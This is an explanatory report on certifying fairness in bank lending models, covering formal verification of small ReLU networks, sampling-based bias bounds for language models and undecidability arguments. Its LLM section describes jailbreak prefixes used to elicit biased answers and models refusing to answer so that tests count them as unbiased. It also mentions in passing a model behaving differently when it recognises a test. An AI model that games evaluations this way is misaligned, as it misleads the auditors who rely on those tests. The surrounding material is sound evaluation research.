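For example, take g = 0 and incomes from 0.75 to 1. The input to h₂ runs from −0.05 to 0.2, so the third inequality gives h₂ ≤ 0.8(x − 0.75). The score is then at least (2x − 1) − 0.8(x − 0.75) = 1.2x − 0.4, which is never below 0.5 in this range. The triangle therefore proves in one step that the network approves all these applicants. Plain intervals give a lower bound of only 0.3.

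*Branch and bound* combines the two approaches. The verifier computes bounds for the whole box and stops if they show whether the specification holds. Otherwise, it splits the problem, either by cutting an input's range in two or by treating a unit's on and off cases separately, and computes bounds for each part. Most tools also search for counterexamples by running the network on promising inputs. The verifier stops when it proves the specification for every part, finds an input that violates it, or times out, and a timeout is not evidence either way.

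The choice of split makes a large difference to the running time. Davis (2026) describes a method that looks ahead at what each candidate split would achieve before choosing one, and reports consistent speedups in two verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes another addition to α,β-CROWN, which removes regions where the bounds already rule out a violation. The tool's developers claim, in a description reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues, that this can cut the running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

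Fairness is also harder to verify because most verifiers were designed for *robustness*, the property that small changes to a given input don't alter the output. In *FairQuant*, Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on two copies of a network merged into one. The verifier found counterexamples in seconds but was not effective at certifying fairness. They explain that a robustness verifier applied to the entire box of inputs checks whether everybody gets the same decision, which is false for any useful scoring network.

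The hand-worked network suggests another reason. Over the full range of incomes, plain intervals put the score between −0.2 and 1 for g = 0 and between −0.2 and 1.2 for g = 1. These bounds alone would allow a change of group to raise the score by up to 1.4. The actual effect is never more than 0.2, but a verifier can establish this only if it tracks the fact that both copies have the same income.

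### Verifiers built for fairness

Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019) describe a tool called Libra in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*. It works partly backwards, finding the inputs that lead to each possible decision. In the hand-worked network, approval requires an income of at least 0.75 in group 0 and at least 0.65 in group 1. Libra then discards the group, leaving only the incomes at which some applicants are approved (0.65 and above) and those at which some are refused (below 0.75). The decision depends on the group where these ranges overlap, from 0.65 to 0.75.

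Backward analysis of a whole network would have to consider every combination of on and off units. Libra therefore begins with a forward pass that takes little computation and cuts the box into parts, never along the sensitive input, until each part has only a few units whose state is uncertain. It sets aside any part that would need cutting too finely and analyses the rest in parallel. Urban and colleagues illustrate this with a credit network that has four hidden units and takes an applicant's age and requested loan amount, both scaled from 0 to 1. With their settings, the tool covered 75% of the box. It proved that age made no difference for amounts up to 0.5 and found that age could change the decision for amounts from 0.54 to 0.75, or 21% of the box. It left amounts above 0.75 unexamined, though the user could return to them with more computing time.

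Even this was a considerable advance. Urban and colleagues say that earlier work with similarly definite guarantees had scaled only to networks with two hidden neurons, though that work addressed other fairness criteria.

CertiFair, the 2022 tool by Khedr and Shoukry, passes its product network to an existing verifier that is sound and complete for ReLU networks. CertiFair also allows a broader definition of similarity, in which two applicants are similar if each feature x_i differs by at most a chosen amount δ_i. If δ_i is zero for every feature except race, two similar applicants are the usual counterfactual pair.

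No useful network can pass with a positive δ for income. Suppose δ is 0.01 and both applicants belong to group 0. The hand-worked network refuses an income of 0.749 and approves one of 0.751, so it fails. Any network that turns a continuous score into approvals and refusals has such a boundary somewhere, and similar people will fall on either side of it. Khedr and Shoukry can still report a partial result by splitting the box along its categorical features, such as sex or type of job, and counting the share of these divisions that contain no counterexample.

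Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues compute the exact regions of the input space in which the network accepts each group, and then measure the volume where those regions differ, instead of looking for a single counterexample. A certificate can then state that this volume is below some limit, and the auditor does not need the bank's training data to obtain it. But the work grows very quickly with the number of features, and a loan application can easily have eleven. Eleven categorical features with ten options each produce 10¹¹ combinations to run through the network. Weighting the volumes by how common each kind of applicant is leads to a similar problem, because eleven continuous features divided into ten bins each also produce 10¹¹ regions.

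Fairify, released in 2023, first divides the box into equal parts and simplifies the network where it can, but it must still use an SMT solver to solve an exact problem for each part. Kim and colleagues found that it could certify only networks with at most about 100 neurons. It often reached a 30-minute limit having certified none of the box or only a tiny fraction of it.

FairQuant, their own 2024 tool, replaces the exact solver with bounds and splits the box only where the bounds are too loose. It bounds one copy of the network for each value of the protected attribute. It certifies a part of the box as fair if both copies always make the same decision there, and as unfair if they always make opposite decisions. Otherwise it splits the part again, up to a set depth. In the hand-worked network, incomes from 0.65 to 0.74 form a provably unfair part because scores there lie between 0.3 and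 0.48 for group 0 and between 0.5 and 0.68 for group 1.

One example in the FairQuant paper is a small hiring network that takes an interview score from 1 to 5, the applicant's sex, and 0 to 5 years of experience, which makes 30 counterfactual pairs differing only in sex. The bounds computed over all 30 pairs together are inconclusive. After splitting the inputs once, FairQuant certifies the 12 pairs with an interview score of 4 or 5, and after a second split it certifies the 6 pairs with a score of 3. It can then guarantee that at least 60% of the pairs get equal treatment, even though the rest include a pair in which the woman gets a positive decision and the man a negative one.

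Kim and colleagues, who developed FairQuant, tested it on networks trained with four standard datasets on bank marketing, credit risk, income and reoffending. It often finished in seconds and was faster and more accurate than Fairify on every network. The developers may have chosen settings that favored their own tool, but they report a speed difference of several orders of magnitude, which settings alone are unlikely to explain.

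Newer work shows that certifying fairness depends on the network as well as the verifier. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) reports 25 verification results, of which 19 were unfair, 6 were undecided and none were certified fair. A faster verifier might have resolved the 6, but the 19 would still be unfair. The paper proposes training networks for fairness from the start. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents PyFair, a tool that follows execution paths through two copies of a network to search for an unfairly treated pair of inputs. PyFair can also certify fairness if it exhausts all the paths, but the paper identifies the explosion in the number of paths as the main obstacle.

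### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers compare general verifiers each year in VNN-COMP, where SobolBox gave its incorrect answers. The 2025 edition ranked seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools on 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. The regular benchmarks contained 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

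The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A newcomer called Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers had created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. The scores for individual benchmarks give a better idea of what is within reach:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What the property covers | Settled by the best tool |
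|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of aircraft states | 186 of 186 |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The entire bounded state space | 12 of 12 |
| CORA (images) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | Sets of inputs around an image | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to an image | 160 of 200 |

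The image networks are much larger, but their properties concern only small regions around particular images. A fairness proof has to cover every applicant in the box, so Cersyve and ACAS Xu are better comparisons. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 hidden neurons, and a bank could reasonably use a scoring network of that size. A fairness proof for such a network therefore looks feasible, although using two copies of the network makes the problem larger, and ten inputs may be considerably harder than five. None of the 30 benchmarks has "fairness" in its name, so the competition has not tested this directly.

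The tools are also becoming better suited to such questions. Since 2026, the competition's language for writing properties has been able to describe several applications of the same network, so a user can state a counterfactual specification without first building a product network. The 2026 competition included 50 instances on the *monotonicity* of ACAS Xu networks. Monotonicity means that a larger input must produce a larger output, so it also compares two runs of one network. PyRAT's developers report that their tool now handles relations between inputs and networks, and the developers of NNV, another entrant, list fairness among the properties its latest version covers.

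These methods are still far from being able to verify language models. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, and some of the properties to be verified for it allow only a single pixel to change. Gemma-3-12B-IT, the model that approved and refused mortgages in the experiment with racially associated names, is nearly 90 times as large. The competition includes vision transformers, which share the basic architecture of language models, but the two in the benchmark devoted to them have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Their developers deliberately made them small and replaced one standard component with another.

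The safeNLP benchmark comes closest to the bank's adviser. One of its two tasks is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. The benchmark's developers reworded each sentence in many ways, found the smallest box containing the resulting lists, and asked verifiers to prove that everything in the box gets the same classification. Such a proof covers only the small network, not the language model, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

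Verifiers still cannot settle many problems of moderate size. Konstantin Kaulen, an organiser of the competition, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of image networks that researchers had trained specifically to be verifiable. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, 2,994 of them (about 5%) timed out, and for one network 14% did. The competition used 60 instances from this collection, most of them chosen to be difficult, and the best tool settled 38.

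### What NP-completeness implies

Zhou and colleagues describe formal verification as NP-complete and slow. For ReLU networks, the NP-complete question is whether any input in a given box produces a forbidden output. "NP" means that a yes answer is easy to confirm, because anyone given a counterexample can run the network on it. "Complete" means that the question is at least as hard as every other question in NP, including *3-SAT*. 3-SAT asks whether a set of variables can be assigned true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", is true.

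The competition has a benchmark that encodes 3-SAT problems as ReLU networks, so that the organisers know the correct answers in advance. A simple encoding shows why verification must be at least as hard:

- Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true.
- The clause "a or b or not c" becomes the unit ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the chosen values break the clause and 0 if they satisfy it.
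- Each variable x also gets the expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero if x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so that "half true" doesn't count.

The clauses can all be satisfied at once exactly when some input makes all of these quantities zero. A fast method for verifying all ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. Nobody has found a fast method for 3-SAT, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

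If they are right, every sound and complete verifier will take an extremely long time on some networks, so timeouts will never disappear. Verification is still possible, because a network has finitely many combinations of on and off units. An exact solver will therefore always finish eventually, which methods for undecidable problems can't guarantee.

The result also concerns only the worst case and doesn't show how hard a particular network is to verify. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive units. When researchers first verified these networks, each instance took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

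How hard a network is to verify depends on its weights as well as its size. A program called Relusplitter converts a network into one that computes the same function but is harder to verify, because more of its units can be either on or off within the box. Engineers can make verification easier by training networks in which most units are stable, meaning always on or always off within the box.

### What the certificate leaves out

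A certificate for the hand-worked network could cover incomes from 0 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 1. It would not cover an applicant with an x of 1.3, whose income is above the maximum the bank used to scale incomes. The bank can send such applications to a loan officer. A box can also be too large and include impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. If the decision flipped for that applicant, the proof would fail even if the claim were true of every real applicant.

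The same problem affects percentages. The hand-worked network's decisions flip across 10% of the income range, but if 40% of applicants have incomes in that part of the range, the flaw affects 40% of applicants. Urban and colleagues' analysis can weight the box by how common each kind of input is, but someone has to supply a realistic distribution.

**Proxies** require a separate check, because a network that receives postcodes but not race will pass any test that changes only the applicant's race. Urban and colleagues point out that a user can name the postcode as the sensitive input, and their tool will then find decisions that depend on it. This works only for proxies that somebody has thought of. The network also fails this check whenever the postcode affects a decision, even for a reason the bank could defend, such as flood risk.

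Rounding can change the answer near the threshold. For x = 0.65 and g = 1, the exact score is 0.5, so the bank approves. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 2x and 0.2 before subtracting 1 also gives 0.5, but computing 0.2 − 1 first gives about 0.49999994, so the bank refuses. The bank refuses the matching applicant in group 0 either way, so the order of addition decides whether this pair is a counterexample. The same problem has occurred in the competition. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) told participants that some inputs were valid counterexamples on one machine but not on another.

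The 2026 rules deal with this by requiring every proposed counterexample to be run in a fixed software environment. An input whose output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earns full points but can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on numerical details. A bank could protect itself by requiring a margin, such as a proof that scores stay at least 0.001 from the threshold, and by referring applicants inside the margin to a person.

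Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 such failures, and its developer attributes the invalid counterexamples to a late bug. Even the winner had one failure. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require tools to output their proofs, so that a separate, simpler program could check them.

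The bias may lie in a part of the pipeline that the proof doesn't cover. Verifiers often can't handle real systems, so people simplify the systems first. One competition benchmark represents a database component that normally consists of several networks, the first of which chooses which one to run next. Verifiers could not easily handle that switch, so the benchmark's developers trained a single larger network to replace them all. A proof about the larger network doesn't carry over to the original component.

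At the bank, other software prepares the numbers before the network receives them. Suppose this software fills in a blank income field with the average income for the applicant's sex. If two applicants differ only in sex and both leave the field blank, the network receives different incomes for them, so a certificate that covers only pairs with equal incomes doesn't apply. To cover this case, the bank would have to add the data-preparation step to both copies of the network before running the verifier.

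## Bounding a bias from a finite number of samples

The bank's adviser is a language model, so the verifiers that work on small scoring networks can't prove anything about it. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*: verifiers need a model's weights, which companies don't release for models such as GPT-4, and the bounds that verifiers compute loosen as models grow, until they are too loose to prove anything.

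Even a perfect verifier would probably find a prompt that gets a biased answer. A model that accepts 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) can receive about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different prompts, and Chaudhary and colleagues expect that there will always be some that produce biased answers. They therefore ask how often a model gives biased answers, not whether it ever does. A tester can estimate this by running the model on randomly drawn prompts and counting the biased answers, without seeing the weights. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of possible prompts.

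### The bound from a clean run

Suppose the adviser gives a biased output with probability p on a randomly drawn case. The chance that n independent cases all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were above this bound, fewer than 5% of such checks would come out clean.

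| Clean samples | Biased rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

These are one-sided bounds, which limit the bias rate only from above. A two-sided interval also gives a lower limit and splits the 5% chance of error equally between the two limits, so 0.025 replaces 0.05 in the formula. With 50 clean samples, the unbiased rate is then at least 0.025^(1/50), or about 0.93. The Clopper-Pearson method extends the calculation to samples that include biased outputs. One biased output in 50 lowers the limit from 0.93 to about 0.89.

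In a system that makes a million decisions a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 still allows 100 biased decisions a day. The 30,000 samples needed to show that rate must all be unbiased. If one is biased, the bank needs about 47,000 samples to support the same claim.

Reducing the chance of a false certificate takes far fewer extra samples than reducing the bound on the rate by the same factor. Cutting that chance from 5% to one in ten billion takes less than eight times as many clean samples, whereas cutting the bound to a tenth takes ten times as many. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, likewise point out that users of their tool, VeriFair, can make the probability of error extremely small. They ran VeriFair on a recurrent network more than 100,000 times as large as any that earlier verifiers had handled.

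The formulas above are valid only if the bank fixes the number of samples in advance. If it keeps sampling until the result looks good, it will issue false certificates more than 5% of the time. VeriFair avoids this problem by using *adaptive concentration inequalities*, which remain valid when the tester decides during sampling whether to continue, so it can stop as soon as it has enough data.

### Certificates for nine language models

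In LLMCert-B, a method by Chaudhary and colleagues, the specification has three parts: a distribution of counterfactual prompt sets, a judge that compares the model's responses within a set, and the model itself. The certificate is a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability that the judge finds no bias in the responses to a randomly drawn set.

The researchers took 250 sentences about professions from BOLD, a public dataset, and asked each model to complete them once for a man and once for a woman. They also took 48 stereotypes from another dataset, Decoding Trust, and varied whether the statement was about Black or White people. Each of these 298 prompt sets got its own certificates, each based on 50 samples. The samples differed only in the *prefix*, text added before both prompts in a pair. Each certificate therefore covers only one pair of prompts, under many prefixes.

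The first kind of prefix was a random string of tokens. The researchers made the second by recombining known *jailbreaks*, which are instructions meant to make a model ignore its safety training, and altering them at random. For the five models with open weights, they also added small random changes to a jailbreak's numerical representation inside the model. The table gives the average limits for the first two kinds, alongside a simple test without a prefix.

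| Model | Gender, no prefix: share unbiased | Gender, random prefix | Gender, altered jailbreaks | Race, altered jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 0.92–1.0 | 0.22–0.42 | 0.85–0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 0.92–1.0 | 0.44–0.67 | 0.66–0.88 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 0.92–1.0 | 0.60–0.83 | 0.73–0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 0.92–1.0 | 0.80–0.96 | 0.93–1.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 99.9% | 0.93–1.0 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.92–1.0 |
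| Vicuna-13B | 99.7% | 0.93–1.0 | 0.93–1.0 | 0.92–1.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.8% | 0.92–1.0 | 0.92–1.0 | 0.92–1.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 99.8% | 0.93–1.0 | 0.91–1.0 | 0.93–1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 0.93–1.0 | 0.92–1.0 | 0.93–1.0 |

Since 0.93 is the highest lower limit that 50 samples can give, an average lower limit of 0.92 means the judge found almost no bias. Mistral-7B looked as good on gender as any other model with random prefixes, but its interval fell to 0.22–0.42 with altered jailbreaks. GPT-4 gave unbiased answers 99.9% of the time with the main jailbreak unchanged, but its interval for the altered versions was 0.80–0.96, which shows why it helps to test a whole distribution of attacks.

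Results differed widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. If every Mistral-7B certificate had been close to the average, the intervals would have been about 0.27 wide, because 50 samples can't give a narrower interval in that range. The average width was 0.20, so many of the individual results must have been much nearer to 0 or 1.

Chaudhary and colleagues first released this work in May 2024, and newer models have since replaced all nine, so the figures don't describe current systems. *Lumos* uses the same specification in its test for sex bias, but reports no new results on bias and refers readers to the original paper.

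The statistics are sound. Chaudhary and colleagues simulated a 50-sample check 1,000 times for each of 11 known rates, and the intervals contained the true rate more than 95% of the time in every case. Errors are more likely to come from the assumptions behind the statistics.

### Independent draws

The formula assumes that every sample is drawn independently from the same distribution. *Lumos* therefore requires that the tools used in a check carry nothing over from one run to the next and that their behaviour not change during the test. For example, a judge that is a language model needs a new session for each pair. The adviser must meet the same conditions. If it remembers earlier applicants, or its developer updates it halfway through, the samples no longer describe one fixed system.

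Repeated runs can also make a sample look larger than it is. Suppose the bank runs 300 applications 100 times each and gets 30,000 clean outputs. This is strong evidence about those 300 applications, but the adviser could still be biased every time on a few unusual applications outside the sample. From 300 clean applications, the bank can conclude only that fewer than about 1% of all applications are like that. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 separately drawn applications.

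### Tests that resemble real use

A bound applies to the distribution the samples came from. It can still be useful if the bank's real applications differ from the test cases to a limited degree. Suppose the bank has shown that fewer than 1% of test cases give a biased output, and no kind of application is more than ten times as common in real use as in the test. Then the rate in real use is below 10%. The worst case would be a bias that affects only a group ten times as common in real use, such as self-employed applicants who make up 2% of the test cases and 20% of the real ones.

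No such limit exists for anything that appears in real use but never in the test. Mistral-7B's certificates for random prefixes gave no protection against jailbreaks. *Lumos* reports an equally large change without any attacker. It tested whether Qwen2-VL, a model that takes images and text, could recognise that a right turn was possible in a driving simulator. With 200 samples per condition, the interval for the proportion of correct answers was 0.78–0.88 in clear weather and 0.03–0.10 in heavy rain. In a braking test, rain made the same model more accurate, so a tester can't assume that the harder-looking condition gives the worse result.

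Public fairness benchmarks may be a poor substitute for the bank's own applications. Voria, De Lucia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bias Ahead* that these benchmarks concentrate on particular stereotypes, which limits how well they anticipate problems in varied real-world settings. They trained a classifier to recognise *sensitive prompts*, which aren't biased themselves but are more likely to draw a biased or inadequate response. The bank could use a similar classifier to test sensitive applications more heavily, provided it then weights the results by how common such applications are.

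The distribution also includes the settings that control how a model picks its words. *Lumos* tested how often two small models kept private email addresses secret under attack. With one output per prompt at the usual settings, the interval for that rate was 0.94–0.99 for both models. When a verifier called Beaver computed limits over everything the models could generate, the average interval was 0.39–0.90 for Llama-3.2 and 0.52–0.76 for Qwen-3. Beaver works for properties where the beginning of an answer is enough to establish a violation, as when an address appears. Unequal treatment usually shows only when someone compares two complete answers, so Beaver can't easily be applied to it.

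*COFT* instead changes how the model generates its answer. It runs each prompt alongside a copy that masks the person's group, and uses both to decide which tokens the model may choose next. Its guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that new cases are statistically interchangeable with those used to calibrate the method. It therefore has the same weakness when applicants change. The guarantee also covers each token separately, so small chances of error can add up over a long answer.

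Applicants may also adapt, for example by copying wording that seems to have helped others. The bank can keep drawing samples from recent applications, but each new bound will describe only the recent past. More samples can't help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

### What the judge misses

Chaudhary and colleagues had three people annotate each of 490 pairs of responses to check their gender-bias judge, which agreed with the majority on 76% of the pairs. When the judge flagged a pair as biased, people agreed 93% of the time, but it found only 50% of the pairs that people considered biased. These figures imply that people saw bias in about 45% of the pairs, while the judge flagged about 24%.

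The effect on a bound is simple to calculate. Suppose the judge catches a share r of the biased outputs and never flags a clean one. It then flags a share rp of all outputs, so a run without any flags limits rp instead of p:

p ≤ (1 − 0.05^(1/n))/r ≈ 3/(rn)

If r is 0.5, 50 outputs without a flag show only that the biased rate is below about 12%, not 5.8%. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the bank needs about 60,000 outputs without a flag.

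Chaudhary and colleagues accept that their bounds are too optimistic for this reason, but assuming that the judge missed half of the biased pairs would not correct every bound. Under altered jailbreaks, the upper limit of 0.42 means that the judge flagged at least 58% of Mistral-7B's pairs on average. If those were only half of the biased pairs, more than 100% of all pairs would be biased, which is impossible. The judge evidently detects a larger share of the biased responses of some kinds than of others, so the bank has to measure r on its own adviser's outputs.

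Judges also raise false alarms. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give a correction for both kinds of error. Let t be the share of biased outputs that the judge flags, and f the share of clean outputs that it flags by mistake. To show that the biased rate is below a limit α, the bank must show that the rate of flags is below

α′ = f + (t − f)α

For LLMCert-B's judge, t is 0.5 and f is about 0.03. If the limit is 10%, the rate of flags must therefore be below 7.7%. The bank must also estimate t and f from a limited number of human labels, and the method lowers the threshold further to allow for the error in those estimates. With 10,000 judged outputs and 490 human labels, 5% of which mark an output as biased, the threshold falls to about 5.6%.

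Using such a weak judge can be worse than using none. Suppose 5% of the adviser's outputs are biased, so it should pass a 10% limit. By Feng and colleagues' formulas, it would pass the check just described about 59% of the time. If the bank used only the 490 human labels, the adviser would pass more than 99% of the time. A good enough judge does better than human labels alone, and Feng and colleagues give the exact condition under which using one helps.

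False alarms make automatic judges especially unsuitable for detecting rare biases. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of clean outputs and catches half of the biased ones. It would flag 1% of outputs from a clean adviser and 1.005% from an adviser that is biased 1 time in 10,000. Measuring the judge's false-alarm rate f precisely enough to tell the two advisers apart would take roughly 10 million human labels, whereas people could check 30,000 outputs directly. It would be less work for people to reread only the outputs that the judge flags, about 300 out of 30,000. This removes the false alarms but does not recover the biased outputs that the judge missed.

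The human labels are also open to dispute. Chaudhary and colleagues looked at examples that their judge had flagged and the annotators had not, and thought the judge was right. Feng and colleagues add that a certificate inherits any bias in the annotations used to calibrate it.

### Refusals that count as unbiased

In several of Chaudhary and colleagues' tests, GPT-4, Claude and Llama passed because they refused to respond. Refusing may be a reasonable defence against a hostile prompt, but the bank learns little from it about how the model treats applicants when it does answer. The judge for racial bias also counted a model as unbiased if it endorsed a stereotype about both groups, a problem that paired tests usually miss.

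An adviser that never gave a recommendation would get a perfect certificate from such a judge. The bank can avoid this by counting only the pairs in which at least one applicant gets a recommendation. If the adviser gives neither applicant a recommendation in 30 of 50 pairs, only the other 20 count as evidence. If all 20 are clean, the bank can conclude only that the biased rate among such pairs is below about 14%. A pair in which the adviser helps one applicant and refuses to advise the other should normally count as biased. The bank should also state the refusal rate in the certificate, since refusing difficult cases can lower a model's biased rate.

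### Choosing the best of several certificates

A 95% bound allows a 5% chance of error for each check, and the chance of at least one error grows with the number of checks. Suppose the bank tries 20 versions of the adviser, all of which give biased outputs 6% of the time. Each version has about a 4.5% chance of giving no biased outputs in 50 samples, so the chance that at least one does is about 60%. If one does, the bank would wrongly certify that version as biased less than 5.8% of the time.

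The *Bonferroni correction* solves this by dividing the permitted chance of error among the checks, so that each of the 20 gets 0.25% instead of 5%. A clean run of 50 samples then supports a weaker bound of 11%, but 100 clean samples bring it back to 5.8%. The bank could also choose a version first and certify it with 50 new samples. Either remedy takes little extra testing, but an outsider who sees only the final certificate can't tell whether the bank used one, so the bank would have to record every check it ran, including the failures.

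The same problem arises if the bank tries several judges and keeps the one that makes the adviser look best. Feng and colleagues advise using separate data to choose the judge, or applying a correction such as Bonferroni's if that isn't possible. When a researcher publishes many certificates, some will be wrong even if nobody chose which ones to publish. With 250 intervals at 95% confidence, we can expect up to about 12 to miss the true value.

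### Biases too rare to sample

A system in heavy use may meet cases that even 30,000 samples do not include. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict what will happen in such cases. They start from each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that running it once produces a given behaviour. A query can have an elicitation probability of 0.1% and still look harmless in an ordinary test.

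The researchers found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. If Q(n) is the level that only one query in n exceeds, −log Q(n) roughly follows a power law in n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by about the same factor. The method fits this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extends it to larger values of n.

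For example, suppose the bank finds that one application in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of a biased decision, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.3% chance. The factor is log(0.003)/log(0.001), or about 0.84. Applying it twice more gives a forecast of about 0.8% for one application in 10,000 and 1.6% for one in 100,000. The bank can make this forecast without seeing a biased decision in the test, provided it can calculate these small probabilities from the model itself. With closed models, it may have to run each application many times to estimate them.

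Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider set of tests, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, which is accurate enough for a warning but not for a certificate. The experiments used old Claude models and covered misuse and actions such as seeking power, not unfair treatment. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most and assumed that future queries would resemble the test queries.

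*Importance sampling* is another way to measure rare outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. The tester samples from the altered model and weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original model gives harmful answers. With 500 samples, the method can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 for a given query, whereas 500 ordinary samples would most likely contain no harmful answers.

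The bank could use this to examine particular applications that worry it, if it had access to the adviser's weights. The estimate would still depend on a judge and would cover only those applications. It could also be much too low if the altered model rarely gave the kind of biased answer that the original gives.

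## Arguments that no general guarantee is possible

A proof about the bank's scoring network covers a box of inputs, and a sample of its adviser's answers bounds the rate of bias under one distribution. Neither shows that a system is free of a bias on every input it could receive. Several recent papers argue that no method can show this, and some conclude that nobody can verify an advanced system even in principle. Most of these arguments rest on well-established theorems, so they apply to the bank's systems only if those systems meet the theorems' assumptions.

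### Finite tests

The simplest argument is that, for any finite set of tests, some system passes them all but fails catastrophically on another input. Yao (2025) states this as a theorem in *The Alignment Trap*. The argument assumes that the tester sees only outputs, that the tests leave some inputs out, and that the system could do anything on those inputs.

The conclusion follows from these assumptions. Suppose the bank tests 30,000 applications. Someone could take a fair adviser, give it a list of those 30,000, and make it refuse every woman whose application isn't on the list. Both advisers would give the same answers in the test, so the bank couldn't use the results to tell them apart.

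**Random sampling** blocks this construction, because whoever built the biased adviser had to know the test in advance. If the bank draws its test cases at random after the adviser is finished, it will almost certainly detect an adviser that refuses every woman outside a fixed list. But it would almost certainly miss a bias that affects one application in a billion.

**Smoothness** can turn a finite test into a proof. In the hand-worked network with one income and one group field, the score never changes by more than 2 per unit of income. Suppose the bank tests incomes of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and so on up to 0.6, or 13 values for each group. Every income in that range is within 0.025 of a tested one, so its score is within 0.05 of a tested score. The highest tested score is 0.4, so no score in the range exceeds 0.45, and the network refuses everyone in it. With ten inputs, the same spacing would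 take 13¹⁰, or about 140 billion, pairs of tests. Text has no comparable measure of distance, since adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

**Access to the weights** adds the most to what a verifier can establish. The limit of 2 came from reading the network's formulas. Outputs alone can't establish it, because a sudden jump could lie between two tested incomes. A verifier that reads the weights can also cover inputs that nobody runs, as the interval calculations did.

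### Rice's theorem

Reading a program's code doesn't always reveal whether its behavior has a given property. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Given any program M and input w, one can write a lending program that first runs M on w, ignores the result, and then approves men and refuses women. This lending program discriminates if M stops, but if M runs forever it never decides on any applicant, so it doesn't discriminate. An algorithm that could tell whether any given program discriminates would therefore solve the halting problem.

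*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (PNAS Nexus, 2026) uses Turing's result and Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that a machine can list and that is strong enough for whole-number arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) also relies on this theorem in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*.

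An algorithm can always settle the bank's statement that "the group field never changes the decision at any income from 0 to 1", even though some other statements are unprovable. A ReLU network needs only addition, multiplication and comparisons, and Gumbau Mezquita himself notes that the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication is decidable.

Rice's theorem doesn't cover the scoring network either, because the network takes a fixed number of steps on an input of fixed size. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, point out that a checker could run such a network on all 2ᴸ possible inputs, where L is the input's length in bits. The question is therefore decidable, but running every input is impractical, since an input of just ten 32-bit numbers has 320 bits and so about 10⁹⁶ possible values.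 Verifiers avoid this by checking whole regions of inputs at once, but the problem is NP-complete, which suggests that some networks will always be too hard for them.

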